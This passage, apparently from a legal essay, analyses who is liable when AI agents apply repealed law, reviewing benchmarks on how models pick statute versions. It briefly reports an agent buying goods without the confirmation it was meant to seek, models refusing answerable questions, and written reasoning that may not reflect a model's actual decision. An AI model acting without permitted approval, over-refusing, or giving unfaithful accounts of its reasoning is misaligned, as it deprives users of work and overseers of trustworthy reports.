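|---|---|
| Text that the model received while working | It knew of the abolition if it had fetched a page about it, and otherwise not |
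| Facts repeated often in its training data | It knew section 21, and that a bill to abolish it was before Parliament |
| The reasoning it wrote out before acting | It knew of the risk if it wrote that the law might have changed; silence proves little |
| Measurements of the model's inner workings | Researchers may one day be able to tell whether it represented section 21 as repealed |
| All the circumstances together | A judge or jury decides whether its attitude to the law was unreasonable |
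| No state of mind required | It broke the law if a reasonable person with its information and abilities would have expected the harm |

The test based on what the model received would let a deployer keep an agent innocent by not letting it search, since the agent would then have no information about laws passed after its training. The last option avoids this problem only if an agent's "information" includes what it could easily have looked up. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its decision, so a log with no sign of guilt is weak evidence of innocence.

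Legal scholars are divided about what a mental state is. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a poll at a meeting in Cambridge of more than forty scholars, mostly from law and computer science. For humans, participants split evenly between trying to find the person's real state of mind and attributing whichever one best explains his behaviour. For AI systems, most preferred some form of the second approach, though many remained sceptical about attributing mental states to software at all. On the second approach, the agent really did make a mistake of law, because the belief that best explains sending a section 21 notice is that section 21 is still in force.

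Some participants argued that it would be unfair to judge whether an AI system had broken a duty without giving it some rights, possibly including defences. An agent might then be able to plead its own mistake. But an excuse spares a defendant from punishment, and it is hard to see what punishing an agent would achieve. Excusing the agent would matter only if it also protected the landlord or the platform, and a court can decide directly whether they deserve protection.

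### Who could have prevented the error

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) thinks blame is a poor basis for deciding who pays, because everyone involved can point to the agent's autonomy. Copying agency law uncritically could make this worse. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has over the agent, so a business might escape liability by exercising less control. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Relevant evidence includes who had access to test results and who could change the agent's design.

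The platform does worst on that test. It could have given the agent a search tool or blocked section 21 notices for private landlords from 1 May. The developer had less control because it did not know which statutes each customer's agent would depend on, but it knew the model's training cutoff and could disclose it. The landlord could have looked up the law but could not change the agent. A mistake of law is not a defence for any of them here, but what each of them knew still matters as evidence of what they could have done.

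Agency law also makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training and supervising an agent, which Kolt considers a useful framework. The platform's choice of AI model is a fairly clear example of selection. This liability covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits software whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Errors caused by outdated law are easier to foresee than most AI errors, because a developer can be certain that some statutes will change while customers are using the model, even if it cannot predict which ones Parliament will repeal.

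Desai and Riedl worry that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will cite that independence to limit their own liability, as an airline tried to do when its chatbot misled a customer. They would turn the duties of a human agent into requirements that engineers can test. A mistake of law would then be a defect, and the platform's best defence would be that it had tested its agent on repealed provisions but the tests had missed this one. They suggest that legislatures could protect companies that prove they followed such good practice. Under *Jerman*, American debt collectors have no such protection for mistakes about their own statute, so giving it to them would require new legislation.

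Gervais and Nay see intention as a tool that the law uses to assign responsibility. They argue that courts can attribute it to an AI system's conduct for some purposes and not others, so the same behaviour might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial. They reject any finding that the system itself is guilty, and say a criminal court should ask whether somebody consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk in deciding to deploy it.

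They support this with an experiment in which an AI agent built a small piece of server software while the researchers disrupted its environment, for example by removing components or corrupting files. In fifty trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different task. They argue that published results like this make it harder for deployers to say that an agent's persistence surprised them. A coding experiment is weak evidence about legal work, but Prior and colleagues tested models on outdated law directly, and a platform that read their results would struggle to deny knowing of the risk. A prosecutor would still have to show that somebody there was actually aware of it. Gervais and Nay suggest that refusing to test a system in a high-risk field could count as deliberately avoiding the truth, which would meet that requirement.

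They would also let courts draw conclusions against a defendant who controls a system but cannot explain what it did. Courts might therefore draw conclusions against a platform that kept no record of whether the old rule came from the model's memory or from a bad web page.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46. The bill became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*, and took effect on 1 January 2026.

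Suppose a tenant in California moves out because of an invalid notice and sues for her costs. The landlord used the agent, the platform used it and perhaps modified it, and the developer built the model. None of them can defend themselves by arguing that the agent chose the notice by itself, which is the excuse that worries Kolt.

The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. The prohibition does not make anyone liable, so the tenant still has to prove a claim, for instance under the state's general rule that people answer for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, which a California Legislature analysis of the bill sets out. Defendants keep their other defences and can present evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also point to the fault of others, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The platform can therefore blame the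 developer for hiding the cutoff, the developer can blame the platform for ignoring it, and both can blame the landlord for not reading the notice.

The statute bars a defendant from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but in the few claims where ignorance of the law matters, it does not bar him from arguing that he did not know the law had changed. Because the statute refers to harm to a plaintiff, it presumably does not apply in a criminal trial, where a defendant's state of mind matters most.

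### When a law-following agent gets the law wrong

The rules on mistake may be more useful to people who design agents than to defendants. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, an approach they call law-following AI. They expect such agents to be able to find the relevant law, track changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases. An agent that didn't track changes could serve the June notice while following the law as it stood in 2025. It could also refuse lawful requests. The *Renters' Rights Act 2025* created a new ground for possession for landlords who want to sell, and an agent working from the old list might decline to use it.

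O'Keefe and colleagues mostly set aside the question of whether an agent that breaks the law by mistake still counts as law-following. They accept that even well-designed agents will sometimes break the law, and treat liability for those cases as a separate matter. Their proposed penalties would apply to people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents that are not designed to follow the law. For some uses, they would require an agent to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before anyone could deploy it. On this view, "law-following" describes how an agent is built, so an agent can meet the standard and still serve an unlawful notice.

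The good design of an AI agent can reasonably affect whether a regulator punishes the developer or the platform, but it should not affect the rights of a tenant who receives a notice from that agent.

A reasonable but wrong reading of an unclear law should then count as compliant. Julio Marrero's reading divided the judges, and a standard that failed an agent for losing such a close argument would also fail many good lawyers. Jerome Hall's objection to excusing sincere misreadings is more serious for software, because copies of one model could apply the same reading in thousands of cases before any court considered it. But once a court has ruled, a developer or deployer can correct every copy of an agent at once, which nobody can do with people.

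Because the repeal of section 21 was unambiguous, the only possible excuse for an agent that served the June notice is that it had tried hard enough to find the current law.

The workshop in Cambridge considered a test in which an agent judges whether an action is legal by predicting what a court would decide. Asking whether a court would uphold a notice served *today* includes the date in the question, but a model that has only old judgments and statutes will still predict what a court would have decided in 2025.

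### How much checking should come before an action

An agent that consulted a human lawyer about every legal question would be too slow to be worth using. Negligence law offers a rough way to decide which checks are worthwhile, associated with the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. For a check on whether a law is still in force, that means

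$$c < p \times r \times L,$$

where *c* is the cost of the check, *p* the probability that the law has changed since the model's cutoff, *r* the probability that the check would reveal the change, and *L* the loss if nobody notices.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a provision has changed, a check catches nine changes in ten, and the loss is a £6,000 penalty. The check is then worth up to £54. Looking up the official text costs pennies, so the agent should always do it, but paying a solicitor £200 would not be worthwhile. In the case of the June notice, however, the agent's training data included a bill to abolish section 21. If that raised the probability of a change to 50%, a check would be worth £2,700, and the agent should have stopped and asked a lawyer if it could not confirm the position itself. The true value of a check would be higher in both cases, because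 £6,000 covers only the landlord's penalty, not what the tenant loses by moving for no reason.

One study discussed at the workshop found that people judging whether skipping a precaution was careless give much more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness, which suggests that jurors do too. Language models did the same. If most letting platforms never check for amendments, a jury might forgive a platform sued for not checking, and an agent told only to "act reasonably" might skip the check for the same reason. It would be safer for the design standard to require the check.

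Agents can also ask the user before acting. Desai and Riedl describe Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025 that was supposed to ask permission before any significant or irreversible step. A reporter's copy nevertheless bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking. But constant questions annoy users and defeat the purpose of having an agent, so Desai and Riedl call for research on when an agent should clarify its instructions at the start and when it should seek confirmation at the end.

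Merely asking the user to confirm an action achieves little when the mistake is one of law. The landlord probably knows less about housing law than the agent does, and if he clicks "yes" he takes on some of the blame without learning anything. The request would be more useful if it included which version of the law the agent had relied on and when the agent had last checked it. He could then make an informed decision, and it would be fairer to hold him responsible for it.

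### Whether human care is enough

Agency law requires an agent to show the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and more if the agent has special skills. The June notice fell short of even the ordinary human standard, because any competent letting agent knew by then that section 21 had been abolished.

Some scholars quoted in the workshop report object that the human standard is too low for AI, which "can and should outperform humans on many tasks". The objection is strongest for small amendments. A conscientious letting agent might learn of a minor change from a trade newsletter a few weeks late, and most people would forgive him. An AI agent can check the official text before it sends a notice, and one check can cover all the notices it sends that day. Forgiving the AI agent because a human would also have missed the change would give up one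 of the main advantages of using software.

In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues describe one proposal under which an AI system's conduct would be unreasonable if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose that human letting agents get 3% of notices wrong and AI agents get 1% wrong. If each group serves half of all notices, the combined rate is 2%, and an AI agent with an error rate of 1.5% passes. The standard rises as better systems spread, so once AI agents serve 90% of notices, the combined rate falls to 1.2% and the same agent fails.

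An average error rate is a poor measure of mistakes caused by outdated law, though. An agent could make no mistakes until 30 April and then get every section 21 notice wrong. If the platform noticed after a week, about 2% of the year's notices might be invalid. That would still be a lower error rate than the humans' in this example, but every tenant who received an invalid notice that week would have been misled. A regulator would therefore need to measure errors just after the law changes.

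Under another proposal, the law would assess an AI and its developer together, and would demand less of the developer the more reasonably the AI behaved. This could go wrong for an agent with no search tool. The agent arguably behaved as well as it could without one, so the developer would get credit even if it had left the tool out. To avoid this, a court would have to judge the agent by what a properly equipped one would have done.

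Kolt sees a further problem with holding agents with special skills to a higher standard. Well-resourced developers might avoid that standard by not building specialised legal agents, leaving the work to smaller companies with less reliable products. A letting platform could also try to avoid it by calling its agent a general assistant. Tying the standard to the task would prevent this, because any agent that serves eviction notices would have to check eviction law first, whatever its maker calls it.

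## Experiments on which version of a law models apply

A deployer is easier to blame for an error that it could have foreseen and easily prevented. Researchers have started to measure how often AI models choose the wrong version of a law, and why. Most of these experiments give the models no search tool, so the results depend on what the models learned in training and how well they use it.

### How TALD-Bench works

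The most detailed evidence of recency bias comes from TALD-Bench, a test that Huang and colleagues built from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments. Half of the judgments apply the Civil Code of 2021, and the other half apply the separate statutes it replaced, which covered contracts, property, inheritance and other subjects.

A model receives the facts of a case and the plaintiff's claims, and has to name the provisions that apply. Huang and colleagues removed the court's reasoning, which would have given the answer away, and used the provisions the court cited as the answer key. Two legally trained members of the team checked the software's extraction on about 1% of the judgments. The key could still contain the courts' own mistakes. For example, Chinese law allows courts to apply the Code to earlier events in some situations, such as where the old law had no rule on the point, and a court could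 have misjudged whether this was one of them.

To get credit for a provision, a model must name both the right provision and the right version of it. Write $y_i$ for the version of provision $i$ that the court applied and $\hat{y}_i$ for the version the model chose, with $-1$ meaning "not cited". The score for a case is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of provisions where } \hat{y}_i = y_i \neq -1}{\text{number of provisions where } y_i \neq -1 \text{ or } \hat{y}_i \neq -1}.$$

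Suppose a court decided a dispute about a 2016 guarantee under the old contract rule and the old guarantee rule. A model names the old contract rule, the new guarantee rule and an unrelated property rule. Leaving out the property rule, the court and the model cited three different provisions. The model matched the court on one, so it scores 1/3. If it had named the new versions of both the contract and guarantee rules, it would have scored zero.

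An average of 0.25 therefore does not mean that a model got a quarter of the cases right. The score also falls when a model picks an irrelevant provision, an error unrelated to time. The new-law cases are a useful comparison because they show how well a model finds the relevant provisions when the newest version is the right one.

### Scores on old and new law

Huang and colleagues tested nine models with reasoning switched on, so they worked through each problem in writing before answering. Each model answered 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases in each of four rounds, so the scores are based on at most 400 cases of each kind, not the full collection. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers added a short reminder about timing, described below.

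| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.350 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 | 0.330 |
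| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 |

Every model scored above 0.70 on new law and below 0.25 on old law. LegalOne-8B, a small model trained specifically on legal material, did no better than the general-purpose models.

The gap could have come from models citing irrelevant provisions in the old cases, so the researchers sorted the errors by type. Each case counted equally however many provisions it needed, so missing two of three provisions added two-thirds of an error. Applying the Civil Code where an old statute governed made up 69 to 94% of errors, depending on the model. The reverse mistake, applying an old statute where the Code governed, never exceeded 14%. Prior and colleagues found that models also often failed to apply superseded provisions of German statutes.

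This bias is harmless in many tasks. For example, an agent that serves a notice today usually needs today's law. The bias is dangerous when the work concerns the past, as with a tax return for an earlier year, or with the landlord whose April notice was valid but who was told by an agent in June to disregard it.

### What the models already knew

Huang and colleagues tested whether poor knowledge of the old statutes could explain the models' results. They used 50 multiple-choice questions, each showing the text of a provision and asking whether it came from the Civil Code or from the earlier statute on the same subject. They chose provisions whose content had changed substantially. For example, the old Succession Law let grandchildren inherit the share of a parent who had died first, and the Code extended this to the children of the deceased's brothers and sisters. The models scored between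 0.88 and 1.00, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

A second explanation is that the models knew both versions but did not know the rules for choosing between them. Another 16 questions tested those rules. One asked which law governs a contract's performance if the parties signed before the Code took effect but the disputed performance came afterwards (the Code does). All nine models scored above 0.80, though with only 16 questions, each answer changes the score by about 0.06.

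More reasoning did not reliably improve scores on old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.014 and 0.026 across its reasoning settings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.131 and 0.146. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.021 with no reasoning to 0.237 at the highest setting, but Qwen3-30B scored 0.292 in its non-reasoning version and only 0.020 in its reasoning version. Although Qwen3-30B is one of the smallest of the nine models tested, its 0.292 was the highest old-law score any of them achieved without help.

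A reminder worked much better. The short version was an instruction to consider when the events happened, what period the law covered, and whether it applied retroactively. It left the choice of which law to apply to the model. With this reminder, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.135 to 0.474, and Qwen3-80B from 0.028 to 0.386. Qwen3-80B reached 0.512 with a longer version, which also included the rule that new law does not normally apply to past events and a list of the main exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 improved much less, reaching 0.156 with the longer version.

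The reminder also changed which models did well. Without it, models' results on three well-known tests of science, academic knowledge and programming were almost unrelated to their old-law scores. The rank correlations were between 0.15 and 0.19, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relationship. With the longer reminder, they rose to between 0.46 and 0.76. The stronger models therefore seem to have had abilities they weren't using without the reminder, although these correlations come from only 10 to 13 model settings.

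Huang and colleagues also looked for signs that the reminder made models reconsider. They took four models whose internal probabilities they could read, and found the places in the written reasoning that mentioned a law's name or the period it covered. At each place they measured the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability the model gives to each possible next word or word fragment. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. With the longer reminder, Qwen3-30B's entropy rose from 0.315 to 0.462 while its score rose from 0.020 to 0.450. This fits the idea that models normally settle on the newer law too quickly. It does not prove it, because a model can be less certain of its next word without weighing two versions of a statute.

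My main reservation is that Huang and colleagues tried the reminder only on old-law cases. A reminder that just pushed models towards old law would also have raised scores on those cases, and could have caused new mistakes in cases that the Code governs. A platform would have to test a reminder on both kinds of case before adding it to its agent's instructions.

### Closer to carelessness than ignorance

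If a model can recognise the old statute and state the rule for choosing between versions, but still applies the wrong one, its error looks more like carelessness than ignorance. A lawyer who knew all this but didn't check the date of the guarantee could not excuse the mistake by saying he didn't know about the old law.

The comparison matters for platforms and users, since the model itself has no legal duties. A platform whose agent missed a recent repeal can at least say that the information did not exist when the developer trained the model. It cannot say this about recency bias, because the training data included both the old and new texts. The Civil Code was already several years old when these models came out. The fix also takes only a few sentences in the agent's instructions, and on the Learned Hand approach even a partial improvement would justify so small a burden. A user such as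 the landlord asking about his April notice, by contrast, has no reason to suspect that an up-to-date model might be wrong because it favors the newer law.

Recalling the right version of a law unaided is harder than recognising a provision from its text, and a model working on a real case has to recall it. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on these 452 questions, at about 61%, and GPT-5.4 scored 60%. When the question named a version and asked only whether it was in force on the date, the same two models scored 93% and 91% with reasoning switched on.

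So some failures on old-law cases may be ordinary gaps in memory, but the 60% figure probably makes those gaps look worse than they are. Li and colleagues found that in the most common kind of error, only the version label was wrong, and GPT-5.4 mostly left the label out. A wrong or missing label is a serious fault in a legal citation, but it does not show that the model relied on the wrong rule.

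### Newer models

Huang and colleagues later ran the same test, without reminders, on the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. The bias was smaller, but every model still did better on new law at every setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.323 on old-law cases at its highest setting, compared with 0.014 for Opus 4.6. The best old-law score was 0.410, from GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort.

Opus 5.5 improved on old-law cases but did worse on new-law cases, scoring 0.717 against 0.820 for Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 still had the higher average across the two halves, at 0.52 against 0.42. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same tradeoff as its reasoning effort increased, rising from 0.029 to 0.360 on old law and falling from 0.803 to 0.614 on new law. A model that applies old law more readily will sometimes apply it to cases that the new law governs.

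Which model suits a deployer depends on its work. Huang and colleagues deliberately made half of their cases old-law cases. A letting platform that mostly handles current notices might sensibly prefer the model that is better on new law, while a firm handling old disputes might choose the other. These tests do not cover the strongest models on sale at the end of 2026, so the current gap could be even smaller.

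### When models prefer the older law

Other experiments found the opposite error. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a test of three AI systems on 60 questions of Indian contract law. On settled topics such as offer and acceptance, they scored between 80 and 100%. On ten questions about a 2018 amendment to the Specific Relief Act and related changes, ChatGPT running GPT-5.2 scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. The wrong answers tended to follow the law from before the amendment. With so few questions, one more right answer would have brought Perplexity level with ChatGPT. The amendment was years old, so a knowledge cutoff probably didn't cause the errors.

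Han and colleagues built LawShift (2025) to test whether models change their predictions of court judgments when the underlying statute changes. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark of Taiwanese law, reports that they mostly did not. It describes even leading models as fragile, with reasoning that relied on outdated concepts from their training data instead of the new provisions.

These results can be reconciled with TALD-Bench if models favour whichever version of a law is discussed most in their training data. China's Civil Code prompted an enormous amount of commentary, whereas Indian courts had written about contract remedies for decades before 2018. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, even a model trained after May 2026 might favour section 21 for a while, because people have written about it since 1988 and pages explaining how to serve a notice would still greatly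 outnumber pages reporting its abolition. Replacing the old model would then be a weaker defence for the letting platform than it seems.

### Telling the model that the law has changed

A simpler test is to tell the model about a change in the law and see whether it can work out the consequences. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) does this with Korean law. In 100 multiple-choice questions, it gives models a summary of a judgment and a description of a later change in the law. The model must choose which combination of dates for the unlawful act and the trial would lead to the same result as the judgment. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

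| Model and reasoning effort | Judgment under the earlier rule | Judgment under the later rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 5% | 60% |
| GPT-5, low | 43% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 20% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 72% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 62% |

The bias towards newer law appears here too. Llama scored zero, whereas random guessing would have got about a quarter of the questions right, so its errors were systematic.

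A little more reasoning made a large difference in CALRK-Bench, unlike in TALD-Bench. This is probably because the questions in CALRK-Bench state that the law has changed, so a model can use the extra reasoning to consider that change. In TALD-Bench, it first has to notice that the date matters. For deployers, both results suggest that reasoning is useful once something has prompted the model to consider timing.

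Only 8 of the 100 questions concerned an amended statute. Another 44 were about provisions that the constitutional court had struck down, and 48 were about changed precedents. These court decisions can follow different rules from amendments on how they apply to past events, so the scores are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary amendments.

In another task, Jung and colleagues asked models why two judgments on the same issue differed. Gemini 3 Flash, at low effort, was right 90% of the time when the text of the law had changed, but 45% of the time when a court had reversed its own precedent. GPT-5 scored 71% and 54%. Changes made by judges seem harder for models to spot than changes made by legislatures.

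### Overruled precedents

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) evaluated five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. The models received the full text of the later opinion, so the experiment tested reading rather than memory. Half the opinions were longer than 17,600 words.

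Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the case that the opinion had overruled 73% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 71% of the time. Some errors were partial, because a model that named only one of two overruled cases got no credit. In worse errors, models named a case that the opinion merely mentioned or one that did not appear in it. GPT-5 was right on 82% of opinions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882, though there were just 17 of these older opinions.

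The researchers then made the task easier by naming both cases and asking whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 got 75% right, but it wrongly answered "no" 55 times and answered "unknown" only three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42% right and answered "unknown" 131 times. Gemini's pattern is safer for a lawyer, because "unknown" prompts a check, while a confident "no" may lead the lawyer to cite an overruled case.

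Zhang and colleagues also reversed the question, asking whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible. Both models scored 100%. This is limited evidence that they compared dates, because the right answer was always no and a model that tends to answer no would do well anyway. All five models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may process long opinions better.

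### How much the wrong version costs

A model can choose the wrong version of a law and still give the right answer. China's Civil Code repeats much of the earlier statutes, but TALD-Bench marks a citation of the Code as wrong in a case governed by the earlier law, even if the rule is the same in both. Its scores therefore overstate how often recency bias would change the outcome for a client.

Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, measured how the version of a law given to a model affects its answer. They gave 13 models the sections that Thai courts had applied, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now, and graded the answers out of ten on the marking scheme of the Thai bar exam. In one case from 2014, a woman died leaving no spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The statute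 did not then list sisters among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that read the current text told the sister, wrongly, that she would be paid.

Reading the current text of an amended section lowered scores by an average of 0.25 points. The loss was 0.45 points on the 428 questions where the rule itself had changed, and there was no loss on the 331 where only the wording had changed. When the section had been repealed and the model had nothing to read, the loss was 0.79 points. These average losses are modest, but an individual client can still get a wrong answer, as the sister did.

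The problem is likely to come up often. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 51% of 156,650 Thai decisions cited law that had since changed. They also reported that none of the 53 legal benchmarks they examined grades models on which version of the law they apply, although one of the 53, TALD-Bench, does. A deployer can still learn very little from a developer's high score on a typical legal test about whether the model will pick the right version.

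Search can find the provision valid on a given date, as the system LegalSearch-R1 does, but someone or something must still decide which date applies.

### From answers to actions

All of these experiments test a model's answers, and none has an agent send a notice or file a form. The closest to an action is a private test that Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thomson*, a report on the AI models of the legal publisher Thomson Reuters. In this test, a user presses the model to rely on a precedent that a court has overruled. In one variant the user wants advice, and in the other he instructs the model to draft the argument.

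Chen and colleagues average the drafting scores with those from a test on spotting missing facts, but they also report the second test's scores separately, so the drafting scores can be worked out. If the average is a simple one, Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 99% on drafting, GPT-5.4 about 86%, and the larger Thomson model about 63%. That would mean the best models almost always handled the overruled case properly.

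This is encouraging, but the landlord's situation is harder. A user who insists on a particular precedent draws attention to it, as the reminder in TALD-Bench drew attention to dates, whereas a landlord who only asks for his flat back gives the agent no such cue. To test his situation, researchers would have to give agents routine tasks, change the law without mentioning it, and count how many notices the agents sent.

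## Experiments on looking up current law

A letting platform could try to fix its agent's outdated knowledge by having it look up the law before it sends a notice. In the most direct test so far, searching a database limited to the law in force on the relevant date at least doubled the share of correct answers, while ordinary web search helped much less.

### The Munich study

Prior and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built their test from six German statutes, including the Civil Code, the Income Tax Act and the Code of Criminal Procedure. An AI model compared successive versions of a provision and wrote questions whose answers were meant to depend on which version applied. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked the 697 draft questions and kept 312. They rejected a draft if, for example, the amendment had changed only the wording or the answer was the same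 under both versions.

In one question, a tenant receives a termination notice on 10 February 2025 and cannot find another home. Ten days later he emails the landlord an objection on grounds of hardship. The landlord replies that it is invalid because it is not a signed letter. That would have been correct in 2024, but since 1 January 2025 section 574b of the Civil Code has allowed objections in "text form", which includes email. A model using only the old rule would wrongly answer that the objection is invalid.

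Of the questions, 115 concern amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024. Prior and colleagues put these to ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data ended before that date. The other 197 questions concern events governed by an older version of the law, and 113 of them depend on one provision and 84 on several. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered this second set.

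Every model answered in four settings: from memory, with web search, and with two kinds of search in a database of dated provisions. Another AI model graded the answers. A legal expert regraded 192 of them and mostly agreed. The table shows the results for the 115 questions about recent amendments.

| Setting | Right outcome, ChatGPT-5.1 | Right outcome, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Governing version applied, ChatGPT-5.1 | Governing version applied, Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
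|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 40% | 24% | 14% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% | 17% | 56% |
| Dated database, by table of contents | 83% | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Dated database, by similarity | 83% | 87% | 75% | 70% |

Even the 40% figure overstates how well the models did, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and guessing would get about half of those right. The models probably did worse than chance on these because the old rule usually leads to the opposite answer. Working from memory, neither model gave fully correct reasoning on any question. With the dated database, the reasoning was fully correct about half the time, so correct answers still often came with flawed explanations.

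Every question behind these figures is about a provision whose amendment changes the answer, so an agent that mostly handles stable areas of law would make far fewer mistakes. But the figures apply to the weeks after a reform such as the abolition of section 21, when a platform's agent would be handling the amended rule every day.

Claude refused 22 questions and ChatGPT refused none, but despite this apparent caution, Claude gave almost as many answers whose outcome was not fully correct (65, against ChatGPT's 69). Claude was right on only 28 of the 93 questions it answered. Both models had instructions to answer only from the legal texts provided. This setting provided none, so the instructions, read literally, required them to refuse every question.

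On the questions about older law, the newer models from the same two companies showed opposite patterns of refusal. Of the 113 single-provision questions, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 when working from memory and at most one when given the dated texts. ChatGPT-5.2 refused one from memory, but 15 and 11 with the two kinds of database search. It seems to have detected gaps in documents more readily than gaps in its own knowledge, which is a problem for an agent that has only its own knowledge to work from.

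### How version filtering works

Version filtering restricts retrieval to provisions in force on the relevant date. For the tenant's email, the Munich system works like this:

1. The software finds the date of the events by looking for text that has the form of a date, such as "February 20, 2025".
2. It discards every version of a provision that was not in force on that date, so the old section 574b disappears.
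3. The model names the statute that probably applies, here the Civil Code.
4. The software ranks the remaining passages by how close they are in meaning to the question, and picks the top six.
5. It passes the full text of the provisions containing those passages to the model, which writes the answer.

At step 4 of the table-of-contents variant, the model itself picks the provisions from an outline of the statute. The two variants did about equally well on recent amendments, and Prior and colleagues conclude that searching the right period matters more than the search method. When they removed the date filter for some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially, though they give no figures.

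A search engine needs the filter because searching by meaning does not easily distinguish two versions of a provision. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) describes this problem in the French tax code, where successive versions of an article often differ by a single rate or threshold. One article on tax-exempt income has had 94 versions.

Cymbler and colleagues tested eleven models on 209 questions about French tax law, each tied to a date. The models answered 3.0% correctly from memory and 2.7% when given the current text of the relevant article. With a search engine that held old versions of the articles and selected by date, they answered 98.3% correctly. The first two scores are low mostly because of the study's design. The researchers had dropped any question that a model answered correctly from memory in a preliminary round, and with one exception the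 current text did not contain the answer.

The 98.3% result is more informative. Even the weakest model reached 95%, so models can nearly always find the right figure when the question states its date and the database holds the old text. But most of the questions named the article and asked only for a number. The Munich questions required a legal conclusion, which is probably one reason their results were lower.

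### When an older version governs

In one of the harder Munich questions, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and the company loses €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, because that was the German cap on the auditor's liability in March 2020 and the old cap applies. Under the current cap of €1.5 million, it would recover the full loss.

Date filtering helped here too, but the gain depended on the model. A weaker model can have the right text and still reach the wrong conclusion. On the single-provision questions, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 35% correct outcomes to 81% with the table-of-contents search, and ChatGPT-5.2 from 50% to 73%, but DeepSeek V3.2 rose only from 37% to 44%. When several provisions mattered, as in the auditor's case, Claude scored 79%, ChatGPT 62% and DeepSeek 45%.

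Models using web search scored about 0.2 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones. No other setting showed a significant difference between the two periods. Prior and colleagues suspect that search engines favour newer pages. The landlord's April notice was still valid in June, but a web search would probably return many pages reporting that section 21 had been abolished. On the single-provision questions, ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with web search than from memory.

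### An agent trained to search by date

In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called LegalSearch-R1 to decide for itself what to look up in Chinese law, whereas the Munich software always ran the same steps. The agent can search the web, open pages and query a database containing every historical version of 16 statutes.

Each version in the database has a validity window, the period during which it was in force. A second model extracts any dates from the agent's query and converts them into a range, so "2004" becomes 1 January to 31 December 2004. The database then keeps only versions whose windows overlap that range. If the law changed during 2004, the database keeps both versions.

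Three methods then rank what is left. One looks for exact keywords, one compares meanings, and the third, BM25, is a standard formula that scores shared words and gives rare words more weight. A provision $d$ gets the combined score

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{3}{60 + r_k} + \frac{2}{60 + r_m} + \frac{1}{60 + r_b},$$

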